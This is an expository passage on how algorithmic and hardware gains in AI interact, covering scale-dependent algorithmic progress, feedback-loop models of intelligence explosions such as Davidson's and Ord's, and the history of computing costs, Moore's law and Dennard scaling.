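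The AI researcher Sara Hooker uses this history in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* to argue that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her argument also implies that new hardware can close off gains. Chips designed for multiplying large matrices put methods that don't rely on this operation at a disadvantage, and researchers may abandon those methods before anyone knows how good they could be.

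Unlike a refitted program, AlexNet achieved something new, because it recognised images more accurately than competing methods. Rapid improvement followed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. Researchers found these improvements, but graphics processors gave them a reason to look and a way to test what they found.

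### Methods whose advantage grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues mainly asked how much algorithmic progress in language models depends on larger computers. An earlier study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this figure one innovation at a time.

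The researchers started with a small Transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. They removed or replaced one modern component at a time and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same prediction error. No single change doubled the computation needed. Reverting four components together increased it by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from the separate tests. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in the original because the other parts don't suit it. If the same is true of Transformers, testing components one at a time exaggerates what each one contributed.

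Researchers trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains changed with scale. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter level.

The curves fitted to these results show how fast the gap widens. Some prediction error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The rest falls in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is the computation used in training. A Transformer can therefore match an LSTM trained with computation C by using an amount proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. Its advantage, the ratio of the two amounts, grows like C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. The later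 improvements to the Transformer hardly changed the exponent, so they help by about the same factor at every scale.

A second gain that depends on scale came from correcting a rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the rule in 2020, and it favoured larger models. In 2022, another team showed with a model called Chinchilla that the two should grow equally. The two rules give similar results for small training runs but diverge as runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed each rule in turn. This gain differs from the Transformer's because larger computers had made an existing mistake more wasteful.

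The table shows the estimated factors at about 10^22 operations, the amount of computation developers used for leading models in 2023. Because the factors multiply, the last column gives each factor's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Source of the gain | Reduction in computation | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
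| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

For a very small training run of 10^16 operations, the total improvement is only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues note that this is less than the 32-fold improvement expected from ten years of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more components per chip.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. The totals above imply lower rates of about 1.3-fold and 2.1-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which discusses the same paper, puts the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 155-fold for a fixed 10^18 operations and 21,400-fold if computation grows as it did historically, or about 1.9-fold and 3.5-fold a year. Although the three pairs of rates differ,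 in each pair holding computation fixed removes between half and two thirds of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Even the slower rate does not represent a steady flow of discoveries. Forethought points out that nearly all of the 155-fold gain at a fixed scale comes from the Transformer. After such a discovery, measured progress can continue without any new idea. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts models (Transformers that use only part of their network for each word), each trained with more computation than the last. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary Transformers it stays at a factor of two, with no growth. Anyone who cites a rate of algorithmic progress therefore has to name the older algorithm used for comparison.

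The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and the estimate for 2023 extends the fitted lines by several orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The authors also acknowledge that LSTMs might do better with more careful tuning, which few people have attempted at large scale. The evidence that the gap widens is stronger than the evidence for its eventual size, because the rise from 7.9 to 29 lies within the range they tested.

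Other evidence suggests that the role of scale may have been understated. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models keeps growing with computation, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. By contrast, it also cites a paper which claims that filtering the training data helps small training runs but harms sufficiently large ones.

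These estimates are all based on operation counts, so they leave out gains from refitting software to new hardware. FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations, so it adds nothing to Gundlach and colleagues' total. Measured algorithmic progress could therefore fall while refitting still produces large gains.

### A model in which software waits for compute

The usual way to combine algorithms and hardware is to multiply them. If A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computation available for training, AI capability is C = A · T, and a doubling of A is worth the same at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues argue in an appendix that this cannot be right if most improvements pay off mainly at large scale. They offer an extreme alternative:

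C = min(A, T) · T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability proportionally as long as A is below T. Once A exceeds T, further improvements to algorithms have no effect until the supply of computation catches up. The example below uses arbitrary units.

| Computation T | Algorithms A | Capability if C = A · T | Capability if C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
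| 10 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 100 |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 400 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

In the third row, researchers have made the algorithms four times as good, but capability has not changed. When computation then doubles from 10 to 20, capability quadruples. One factor of two comes directly from the extra computation. The other comes from algorithms that already existed, and is a reopened gain in the strict sense. The last doubling, from 40 to 80, only doubles capability because no unused algorithms are left.

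With a fixed supply of computation, capability can never exceed T², no matter how good the algorithms become. A software loop running on fixed hardware would therefore level off, even if AI fully automated the research.

The same formula applies when computation keeps growing. If T grows fourfold a year, the ceiling T² grows sixteenfold a year, so capability cannot grow faster than that for long. Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year and start below T. Capability then grows twelvefold a year. Automated research could raise this to sixteenfold. If A started far below T, capability could grow even faster until A caught up, but after that the growth of computation would limit it to sixteenfold a year. That is extraordinarily fast, but it is steady exponential growth. In this model, capability growth can keep accelerating only if the growth of computation also accelerates.

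The experiments do not support anything this extreme. In Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, better algorithms still brought a 20-fold gain at 10^16 operations, and the Transformer's advantage grew gradually with scale rather than appearing suddenly at a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues present the formula as a limiting case. The truth probably lies between that formula and simple multiplication, which would mean that software can improve on fixed hardware, but more slowly than past trends suggest.

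### Did growing computation steer the research?

Cunningham and colleagues also give another explanation for the same data. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more computation every year. They had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed supply, or to design algorithms for computers far larger than their own, which they had no way to test. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors concentrate on whatever their circumstances make profitable. If the supply of computation stopped growing, researchers or AI systems could turn to methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

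If this explanation is right, the slow progress at small scale is weak evidence of what a determined effort could achieve there. A rate of 1.5-fold a year would be partly a by-product of research with another aim. Rapid self-improvement on fixed hardware would still be possible, but researchers would have to find different kinds of methods.

Forethought suggests that hardware matters for discovery as well as for incentives, because a method whose advantage grows with scale is easier to notice in a large experiment. At current scales, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, but at small scale, careful tuning of the LSTM might hide the difference. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods could do worse than their rivals in small tests and better in large ones, so researchers without enough computation would reject them.

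A Forethought paper concludes that the dependence of software gains on scale could either lower or raise a forecast of progress on fixed hardware. It lowers the forecast because past progress at a fixed scale was slower than people had thought. It could raise the forecast because each new scale may make new methods available, and those available at a later scale could offer much larger gains than the earlier ones. If so, a software loop that starts after another large increase in computation could go further than one that starts now.

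The NanoGPT speedrun is a small test of what people can find when the target and hardware are fixed. Its 31-fold speedup in less than two years is well above any of the small-scale rates given here. The comparison is loose, because the contest measures time instead of operations, and some of the techniques contestants borrowed may have come from researchers with far more computation. But the training method Muon went the other way, from a small model to much larger ones.

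## When successive gains add up to acceleration

A new chip can allow software to improve again, and better software can help engineers design the next chip. This cycle can continue for decades without accelerating. Whether it accelerates depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before, and on how long each gain takes.

### Adding up the gains

Improvements multiply, so it is easier to count them in doublings, which add. Suppose the first gain is one doubling and each later gain is r times the last. If r is 0.5, the gains of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on add up to two doublings, so the technology never becomes more than four times as good. The total is 1/(1 − r) doublings for any r below 1, and it has no limit if r is 1 or more. An r of 0.9 gives ten doublings, or a factor of about a thousand, while an r of 0.99 gives a hundred doublings. A small error in r therefore changes the limit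 greatly when r is close to 1.

These totals leave out time. The growth rate during each round is the gain divided by the time it takes, so if each interval is q times as long as the last, the growth rate is multiplied by r/q each round. In the table, the first gain is one doubling and takes two years.

| Gain ratio r | Interval ratio q | Growth rate from round to round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
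| 0.8 | 1 | Falls by 20% | Slows towards a ceiling of 32 times the starting level |
| 1 | 1 | Constant | Doubles every two years |
| 1.2 | 1 | Rises by 20% | Accelerates, but is finite at every date |
| 1 | 0.5 | Doubles | Infinite after four years |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Rises by 60% | Accelerates, then stops at 32 after four years |

Equal gains at equal intervals, as in the second row, give only steady exponential growth. Growth accelerates only if r is larger than q. The fourth row is Yudkowsky's series. In the last row, the gains shrink but the intervals shrink faster, so growth speeds up all the way to the ceiling, and the growth rate alone gives no sign that the ceiling is near.

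### Two technologies that speed each other up

So far r is just an assumption. Economists have worked out what determines it when each technology helps research on the other. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a general model of such networks. With only two technologies, software S and hardware H, and a fixed number of researchers, it reduces to

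dS/dt = S^(1−βS) · H^φS

dH/dt = H^(1−βH) · S^φH

Each line is the growth equation for a single loop, multiplied by a factor for the spillover from the other technology. φS represents the spillover from hardware to software research, and φH represents the spillover from software to hardware research. Dividing by S and H gives growth rates of S^(−βS) · H^φS for software and H^(−βH) · S^φH for hardware.

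Suppose hardware improves by an extra 1 percent. Software then grows φS percent faster than before. But each 1 percent that software advances lowers its growth rate by βS percent, so the boost is used up once software has gained an extra φS/βS percent. This is the reopened gain. By the same reasoning, each extra 1 percent of software reopens φH/βH percent in hardware. After one full turn, the initial 1 percent has become

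(φS · φH) / (βS · βH)

percent, which is the loop strength. If φS · φH is larger than βS · βH, each turn returns more than went in, and growth accelerates. Davidson and colleagues call this explosive growth.

This example assumes a βS of 1 and a βH of 0.2, a low value that comes from comparing chip progress with the research effort behind it. The spillovers in the table are illustrative, not estimates. The last two columns describe the long run, after the effect of the starting levels has worn off.

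| Both spillovers | Loop strength | Time for each software doubling, compared with the last | Time for each hardware doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% longer | 15% longer |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 16% longer | 6% longer |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 5% shorter | 2% shorter |

With spillovers of 0.3, an extra 1 percent of hardware reopens 0.3 percent in software, which reopens 0.45 percent in hardware. The next turn adds about 0.2 percent more hardware, and if the loop continues, the hardware gains total 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 percent. Reopened gains therefore add about 80 percent to the value of any improvement in chips. They also make growth slow down much less, since software ends up growing like t^4.5 instead of t. Each doubling still takes longer than the last, so growth keeps slowing, but there is no ceiling on how far the technologies can improve. The 1.8 percent limit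 applies only to the effects of the extra 1 percent of hardware, while both technologies continue to improve through their own research.

With spillovers of 0.5, each turn returns a 1.25 percent gain for every 1 percent gain, and both technologies reach infinity at a finite date. The two loops can therefore accelerate together, even though each would slow down alone because its β is positive.

But the acceleration can be very gentle. In this example, each hardware doubling takes only 2.3 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes two years, all the doublings together take about 88 years, and for the first decade or two an observer could easily mistake the curve for steady exponential growth. If the first takes two months, all the doublings together take about seven years. Loop strength determines whether growth accelerates, but the date of the explosion also depends on how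 fast the technologies were improving at first.

The condition multiplies the two spillovers, so the loop strength is zero if either spillover is zero. Faster chips may help programmers enormously, as they did with FlashAttention, but if the resulting software does nothing for chip research, φH is zero. Software then benefits from hardware growth without adding to it. Repeated examples of one technology reopening gains in the other are not evidence of acceleration unless there is also evidence of an effect in the opposite direction.

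### More technologies and more paths

In a larger network, an improvement in one technology can feed back to it by several paths. When only one technology accumulates improvements, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each path to get the strength of that loop, then add the strengths together. Two loops with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 are each too weak to cause acceleration, but if both start and end at that technology, their combined strength of 1.1 is enough.

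For several accumulating technologies, Cunningham and colleagues use a more general rule from Davidson and colleagues. One way to apply it is to write down how much an extra 1 percent in each technology adds to every technology, including itself, and then pass a small gain in any of them through the network repeatedly. In the long run, each round multiplies the gains by the same average factor, called the dominant eigenvalue. Growth accelerates if this factor is above 1. With only software and hardware, a gain takes two rounds to complete the loop, so the factor is the square root of the loop strength, or about 1.12 when the loop strength is 1.25.

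Burtsev applies the same rule to research organisations. Suppose a 1 percent gain at any one of three laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.6 percent at that laboratory and 0.25 percent at each of the other two. No laboratory could accelerate alone, but the network could, because each 1 percent gain returns 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 percent in total. A study of any one laboratory would find a loop too weak to produce acceleration.

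Burtsev also simulates an open group of laboratories with 20 percent less research effort than his reference case, and a set of rival blocs with 20 percent more. The blocs reach his threshold for general AI first, but they then take 4.4 years to reach a much higher threshold, while the open group takes 2.8. All the numbers are illustrative, and he assumes improvements take twice as long to feed back in the blocs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of openness.

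### Automation and money

Spillovers are hard to observe, but the research tasks that machines do are easier to count. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) compares AI with older technology, in which better chips already power better tools for designing chips. According to the paper, AI may be different because, as it replaces people in more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the research that leads to the next one.

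Davidson and colleagues include this share in their model, along with the money that pays for more research. In a simplified version, the supply of AI labour equals AI software efficiency times hardware performance per dollar times hardware spending. A 1 percent increase in any of these gives 1 percent more AI labour. If AI does a share f of the tasks in a field, and AI and people can partly replace each other, 1 percent more AI labour gives the field f percent more research. The field can then advance an extra f/β percent before its growth rate falls back.

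Money provides another path. Higher output pays for more hardware, and output rises when research improves technology in the rest of the economy or when AI does more of the production itself. If spending on hardware grows in proportion to output, the condition for acceleration has four terms:

fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/βA + fY > 1

Here fS and fH are the shares of software and hardware research tasks that AI does, fA is its share of tasks in all other research, and fY is its share of tasks in producing goods and services. The last term has no β because buying more of an existing chip requires no new ideas.

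With a βS of 1 and a βH of 0.2, software research contributes fS and hardware research contributes 5fH. Automating a given share of hardware research contributes five times as much as automating the same share of software research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen more slowly for chips than for software. The next table gives the thresholds of Davidson and colleagues, and its last column shows what the simplified condition would require if βH were twice as large.

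| Where AI does the same share of tasks | Threshold | Threshold if βH were 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research alone | 20% | 40% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 29% |
| All sectors | 13% | about 19% |

The formula gives the first two thresholds directly, as 1/5 and 1/6. The 13 percent figure fits if 1/βA is about 0.7. If only software research were automated, it would have to be fully automated, and the sum would still reach only 1, the borderline for steady exponential growth.

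These shares are surprisingly low, almost entirely because of the value of βH. Adding software research to hardware research lowers the threshold by only three percentage points, while doubling βH raises the hardware threshold by twenty. The thresholds also don't establish when acceleration would become noticeable. An economy that automates 21 percent of its hardware research meets the condition, but its loop strength is only 1.05, and each turn of the loop requires designing and manufacturing new chips. If the first hardware doubling takes years, the acceleration may not be noticeable for a very long time.

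In the paper's simulation, calibrated to recent AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and growth reaches infinity within six years. The simplified formula helps explain why automating just 5 percent of tasks elsewhere matters. Software research contributes exactly 1, hardware research adds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, and the remaining two terms add slightly less than 0.1, for a total loop strength of about 1.3. Software supplies most of that, but the system would not cross the threshold without the automation in other sectors.

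The simulation uses an assumed level of automation, not the present one. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the current AI research loop below its threshold. Their model also includes a loop that bypasses algorithms, in which more capable AI raises output, the output pays for more computation to train AI, and that computation makes the AI more capable.

### If the tasks or the difficulty change

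The formula assumes that f stays at its starting value as AI labour becomes abundant. This can hold if extra work on the tasks AI can do makes up for a shortage of work on the rest, but it fails if research consists of steps that people and machines must complete one after the other.

Suppose AI does steps that initially take 20 percent of a hardware research project's time, and people do the rest. By Amdahl's law, AI's steps take a smaller share of the time as AI labour grows. The strength of the hardware loop is five times that share, so the loop weakens as the share shrinks.

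| AI labour, compared with the start | Share of project time spent on AI's steps | Strength of the hardware loop | Share of the original work AI must do to keep the strength at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0 | 20% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.12 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.01 | 96% |

With ten times the AI labour, the loop has lost nearly nine tenths of its strength. To prevent this, the human share of the original work would have to fall from 80 percent to 29 percent by then, and to 4 percent by the time AI labour had grown a hundredfold. Davidson and colleagues add bottlenecks to their model and find that the result still holds if tasks are automated fast enough. The example suggests that the required pace can be demanding, and the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest for machines. Some steps may not depend on labour at all. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence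 explosion?* lists computation for experiments and training data as limits that could slow software progress.

A second assumption is that doubling the number of researchers doubles a field's pace, but in practice researchers duplicate some of each other's work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) accounts for this by raising research labour to a power λ of at most 1. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software progress can accelerate only if λ is larger than βS. A βS of 1 therefore rules out acceleration through software alone, and any duplication would make the growth rate fall over time. The correction would be smaller if the estimate of βS already included duplication, as estimates based on past research effort partly do.

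β can change too. In the two-technology example with spillovers of 0.5, a rise in βH from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the loop strength from 1.25 to 0.63. Chips that approached a physical limit would produce this kind of rise, just as β rises for a program that already uses most of a chip's capacity.

In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as a field approaches the frontier of what its current methods can achieve, while AI gains a larger role in the research. In one scenario, loop strength starts at 0.75, passes 1 when the field is about 11 percent of the way to the frontier, peaks at 1.06, and drops back below 1 at about 30 percent. Feedback in this scenario cuts the time to get halfway to the frontier from 24 years to 13, and the time to get 80 percent of the way from 96 years to 25. In another scenario, loop strength never reaches 1, but feedback still brings the 80 percent mark forward by 22 years.

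None of these parameters comes from a direct measurement, so the dates mean little in themselves. The effect of new methods is more useful to consider. When someone discovers a method that moves the frontier outwards, research becomes easier again, loop strength jumps, and a new period of acceleration can begin. Burtsev expects that a technology could go through several such episodes with slowdowns in between, so reopened gains can produce repeated bursts without lasting acceleration.

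Ord points out that in models like that of Davidson and colleagues, the acceleration is in the efficiency of AI that already does research as well as a person. A given number of chips can run more and more of these AI workers, but the workers don't become more intelligent. He regards the result as something like a lower bound, because developers could also use some of the research to make AI smarter whenever that worked better. But there may be some problems that no number of equally able workers could solve.

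### The time each turn takes

In the equations above, every improvement feeds back immediately, but in the software and chip loops feedback takes months or years. Ord calls the time one turn of a loop takes its generation time. He proves that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

If every turn takes at least a day, only a finite number of turns can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so performance on that date is finite no matter how fast the gains grow. Performance can reach infinity by some date only if the lengths of all the turns add up to a finite time and the gains add up without limit. If each turn is q times as long as the previous one and each gain is r times as large, q must be below 1 and r must be at least 1.

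Meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other, so a small change in how the delays shrink can matter more than a huge difference in the gains. Suppose the nth turn takes 1/n years. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so only finitely many turns finish by any given time, and performance stays finite even if each turn multiplies the current level A by 2^A. If the nth turn instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many turns fit into about 101 years. Performance then reaches infinity within that time even if the nth turn adds only 1/n to it.

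Doubling time is a poor substitute for generation time because it mixes the length of a turn with the size of the gain. It can fall towards zero even if every turn takes the same time. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would reach about 310 times its starting value. An economist might extrapolate these figures to an explosion, because in the standard growth equation with a constant β, any acceleration leads to infinity at a finite date. If turns have a fixed length, however, the measure stays finite at every date.

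Yudkowsky's series passes the test because each generation takes half as long as the one before. Ord finds the same series in a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to double with each generation. The speed of the nth generation can grow in proportion to n², but growth in proportion to n is too slow.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. It takes an AI system only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and manages its work. But this changes only a small part of what makes the system good at research, so the gains should soon run out if the model itself stays the same. A better training method takes months to produce gains, and a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. A loop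 that includes new chip technology can therefore produce large gains but still be slow.

If the generation time falls until it reaches a minimum, growth accelerates and then becomes steady again at a much higher rate. Suppose each turn doubles performance, the first takes twelve months, and each later one is 10 percent shorter. Without a minimum, performance would reach infinity after ten years. If no turn can take less than a month, acceleration ends after about nine years, when performance is nearly 17 million times the starting level. From then on it doubles every month, and after ten years it is roughly nine billion times the starting level. Eventually the gains may shrink and performance may level off at a ceiling, the last of the phases Ord describes.

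The same interpretation applies to the six-year simulation. Ord is not sure anyone working on such models expects a quantity to become infinite in reality. The result means growth becomes extremely fast before some limit missing from the model slows it. One such limit, a minimum generation time, could take effect early enough to prevent most of the explosion, or only after the technology had improved by many orders of magnitude.

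A delay also limits acceleration that never approaches infinity. Burtsev calculates that an extra gain can grow at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ, where R is the loop strength and τ is the delay before the gain feeds back. At that rate, the extra gain multiplies by R once per delay period. With a loop strength of 1.25, it can grow by at most about 12 percent a year if the delay is two years, and about 56 percent a year if the delay is six months. More researchers or more money can bring a loop closer to this maximum, but only a shorter delay or a higher loop strength can raise it.

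These results make it difficult to recognise an explosion from measurements. Even without delays, growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date if β changes. Ord's example is the equation dA/dt = A log A. Its β is always slightly negative, so growth keeps accelerating, but β moves towards zero as A rises, and A remains finite. Over a short period, data from this equation could look the same as data from one that reaches infinity, or from a temporary spurt. Ord therefore treats a measured acceleration as limited evidence of an explosion, and recommends also measuring how the strength of the feedback changes over time and how far the generation time can still fall.

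## Semiconductors: many technologies behind one trend

Computing offers the longest test of whether a new technology can restart gains, because engineers have replaced its underlying technology several times while the cost of a calculation kept falling. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares the speed and cost of 253 devices with those of a person working by hand. Mechanical calculators gave way to relays (switches moved by an electric current), then to vacuum tubes, transistors and finally microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip.

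### A century and a half of cheaper calculation

No single task spans the whole record, so Nordhaus linked several measures into one index, on which a person scores 1. He measured the earliest machines by how fast they added numbers, machines from the 1940s onwards by formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory, and recent ones by how long they take to run standard test programs. Small errors could build up as measures are linked, so a colleague checked the index by running 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell computer. The test put the machine at 470 billion times a person's computing power, compared with 410 billion on the index.

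By 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of a given amount of computation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion. The halving times below follow from Nordhaus's estimate of the rate of decline in each period.

| Period | Main technology | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | Mechanical calculators, then relays | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 1.5 years |
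| 1955–1965 | Vacuum tubes, then transistors | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | Transistors, then microprocessors | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 1.1 years |

The largest change came in the 1940s. A statistical test dates the break to 1944, though neighbouring years fit the data about equally well. The rate before the break is very uncertain, because estimates of the speed of early machines differ by up to a factor of three. Another of Nordhaus's comparisons gives gains of about 3 percent a year before the war, or a doubling about every 23 years. On either figure, progress became at least ten times as fast within a few years.

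Costs fell no faster after transistors replaced vacuum tubes around 1960 than before, and the spread of microprocessors in the 1970s did not speed up the decline either. The only clear speed-up after 1945 began around 1985, fourteen years after the first microprocessor and without a change to a new technology. If new technologies made further gains in computing possible, they mostly kept progress from slowing.

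Nordhaus could not explain why progress was slow in the years before 1985, but a change in the mix of machines may be part of the reason. The typical computer in his sample had half as much memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s, which suggests that small personal computers had entered the sample. Some of the speed-up after 1985 may be a recovery from that change. But the speed-up also appears over longer periods. Costs fell by 37 percent a year between 1945 and 1980 and by 64 percent a year afterwards, on a logarithmic scale. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for computing, describes a similar speed-up, with performance per dollar doubling every seven years until 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that.

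### Smooth acceleration or a few steps

A staircase and a smooth upward curve can look alike in scattered data. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tried to tell them apart in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six measures: how densely devices store information, how fast cables carry it, how fast computers process it, and a cost-adjusted version of each. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only devices that set a record in their time.

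The researchers fitted the curve

y = (1 + λ(a + bt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and a, b and λ are numbers chosen to match the data. This has the same form as the solution of the growth equation for a single loop, with λ in place of β, so a λ of zero means steady exponential growth and a negative λ means acceleration. In all six series λ was negative, by a statistically significant amount, so Nagy and colleagues rejected steady exponential growth. The dates at which the curves reach infinity were too uncertain to mean anything.

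A negative λ does not show that β was negative, because the growth equation assumes a fixed number of researchers, while these curves reflect everything that affected progress, including the industry's growth. In the United States, computers, software and office equipment grew from 0.1 percent of the capital stock in 1945 to 2.3 percent in 2000, according to Nordhaus's figures.

Nagy and colleagues also tried a curve made of two exponentials, in which growth is steady at one rate until some date and at another after it. They fitted the date to the data and penalised the curve for its extra parameters. It scored better than smooth acceleration in five of the six series, but the margins were small, and the researchers call the comparison inconclusive. They distrust the two-piece curve for forecasting because a trend that has changed once may change again.

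The evidence for acceleration in computing depends heavily on the 1940s. Without the pre-1945 data, Nordhaus's record shows four decades of slowing progress, one speed-up around 1985 and a slight slowdown after 1995. Storage and bandwidth also accelerated, but a single change of pace fits those series about as well as continuous acceleration.

Doubling times for ordinary processors got longer after the data ended, although the smooth curves also imply that they should have kept getting shorter. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, used standard test programs to extend Nordhaus's work to 2022. Performance rose by a factor of roughly 100 after 2000, or one doubling every 3.3 years. If the earlier acceleration was real, it was temporary, as was the acceleration in world population growth.

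### The three factors Moore named

Since the 1960s, most of the progress has come from fitting more components on a chip. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, by the lithography engineer Chris Mack, explains how this began. Manufacturers used to wire separate transistors together by hand, which becomes impractical as circuits grow. In an integrated circuit, they make the components and the wiring together in one piece of silicon. Fairchild Semiconductor announced its first integrated circuit, which had four transistors, in 1961. Early integrated circuits cost far more than hand-wired ones, and almost the only buyers were NASA and the US military.

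Gordon Moore, Fairchild's head of research, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, from about 64 to 65,000. He meant the number that minimizes the cost per component. Adding components spreads a chip's cost over more of them, but beyond some point defects ruin too many chips. In 1975, Intel, which Moore had co-founded, was preparing a memory chip with 32,000 components, which was roughly 500 times the 1965 number and half of what he had predicted.

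That year Moore separated the growth into three factors: smaller components, larger chips and "device cleverness", meaning less unused space between components. He attributed about half of the growth to cleverness. Intel's new memory chip packed its components in a tight grid with no space left to save, so Moore expected this factor to run out. The other two factors would then produce one doubling every two years instead of every year.

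Better packing can only fill wasted space, so if components already fill half of a chip, it can double their number at most once. The other two factors were not close to such a limit, so growth continued, but at half its former rate. Intel later abandoned the memory chip because the chip made too many errors, but the number of components on microprocessors has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity now called Moore's law.

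### Dennard scaling and the stall in clock speed

For about thirty years, making transistors smaller also made them faster without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described how in 1974. Suppose engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, to 0.7 of their former values. Each transistor then takes half the area and can switch about 1.4 times as often because the distances are shorter. The energy of each switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its former value, so the energy falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about 0.35, of what it was. A chip of the same size then has twice as many transistors switching 1.4 times as often at 0.35 of the energy, so it gives off about the same heat as before.

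The table shows what one such generation does to a given area of chip, depending on what happens to the voltage.

| | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage fixed, clock speed still rises | Voltage and clock speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of transistors | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.35 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Heat | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Dennard scaling, the first column, ended in the early 2000s, when transistors became smaller than about 100 nanometres and electrons began to leak through them even when they were switched off. According to IEEE Spectrum, engineers could then no longer lower the voltage substantially, because they needed it to keep the transistors fully off. Raising the clock speed would then have doubled the heat with every generation, so manufacturers largely stopped raising it. Clock speed had grown from 5 million cycles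 a second in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, doubling about every 2.2 years. It then stalled at around 3.5 billion.

Moore's law in the strict sense still held, since the number of transistors kept doubling. But programmers could no longer rely on next year's chip to run the same program faster.

### Several cores instead of one fast one

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Coyle and Hampton compared how quickly a computer finishes one task with how many tasks it completes in a given time. Speed on single tasks grew more slowly after about 2005. The number of tasks completed kept growing at nearly its old rate until about 2015, when its growth slowed too. Coyle and Hampton chose these two dates in advance instead of estimating them, so the real changes may have come a few years earlier or later.

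How much the extra cores help depends on the work. If 10 percent of a job has to run in sequence, Amdahl's law limits 100 cores to a speedup of about 9. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more cores often choose a larger job instead of finishing the old one sooner. If the sequential part stays the same and the parallel part grows in proportion to the number of cores, 100 cores can do about 90 times as much work in the time one core needs for the original job. Searching web pages and training neural networks are jobs of this kind.

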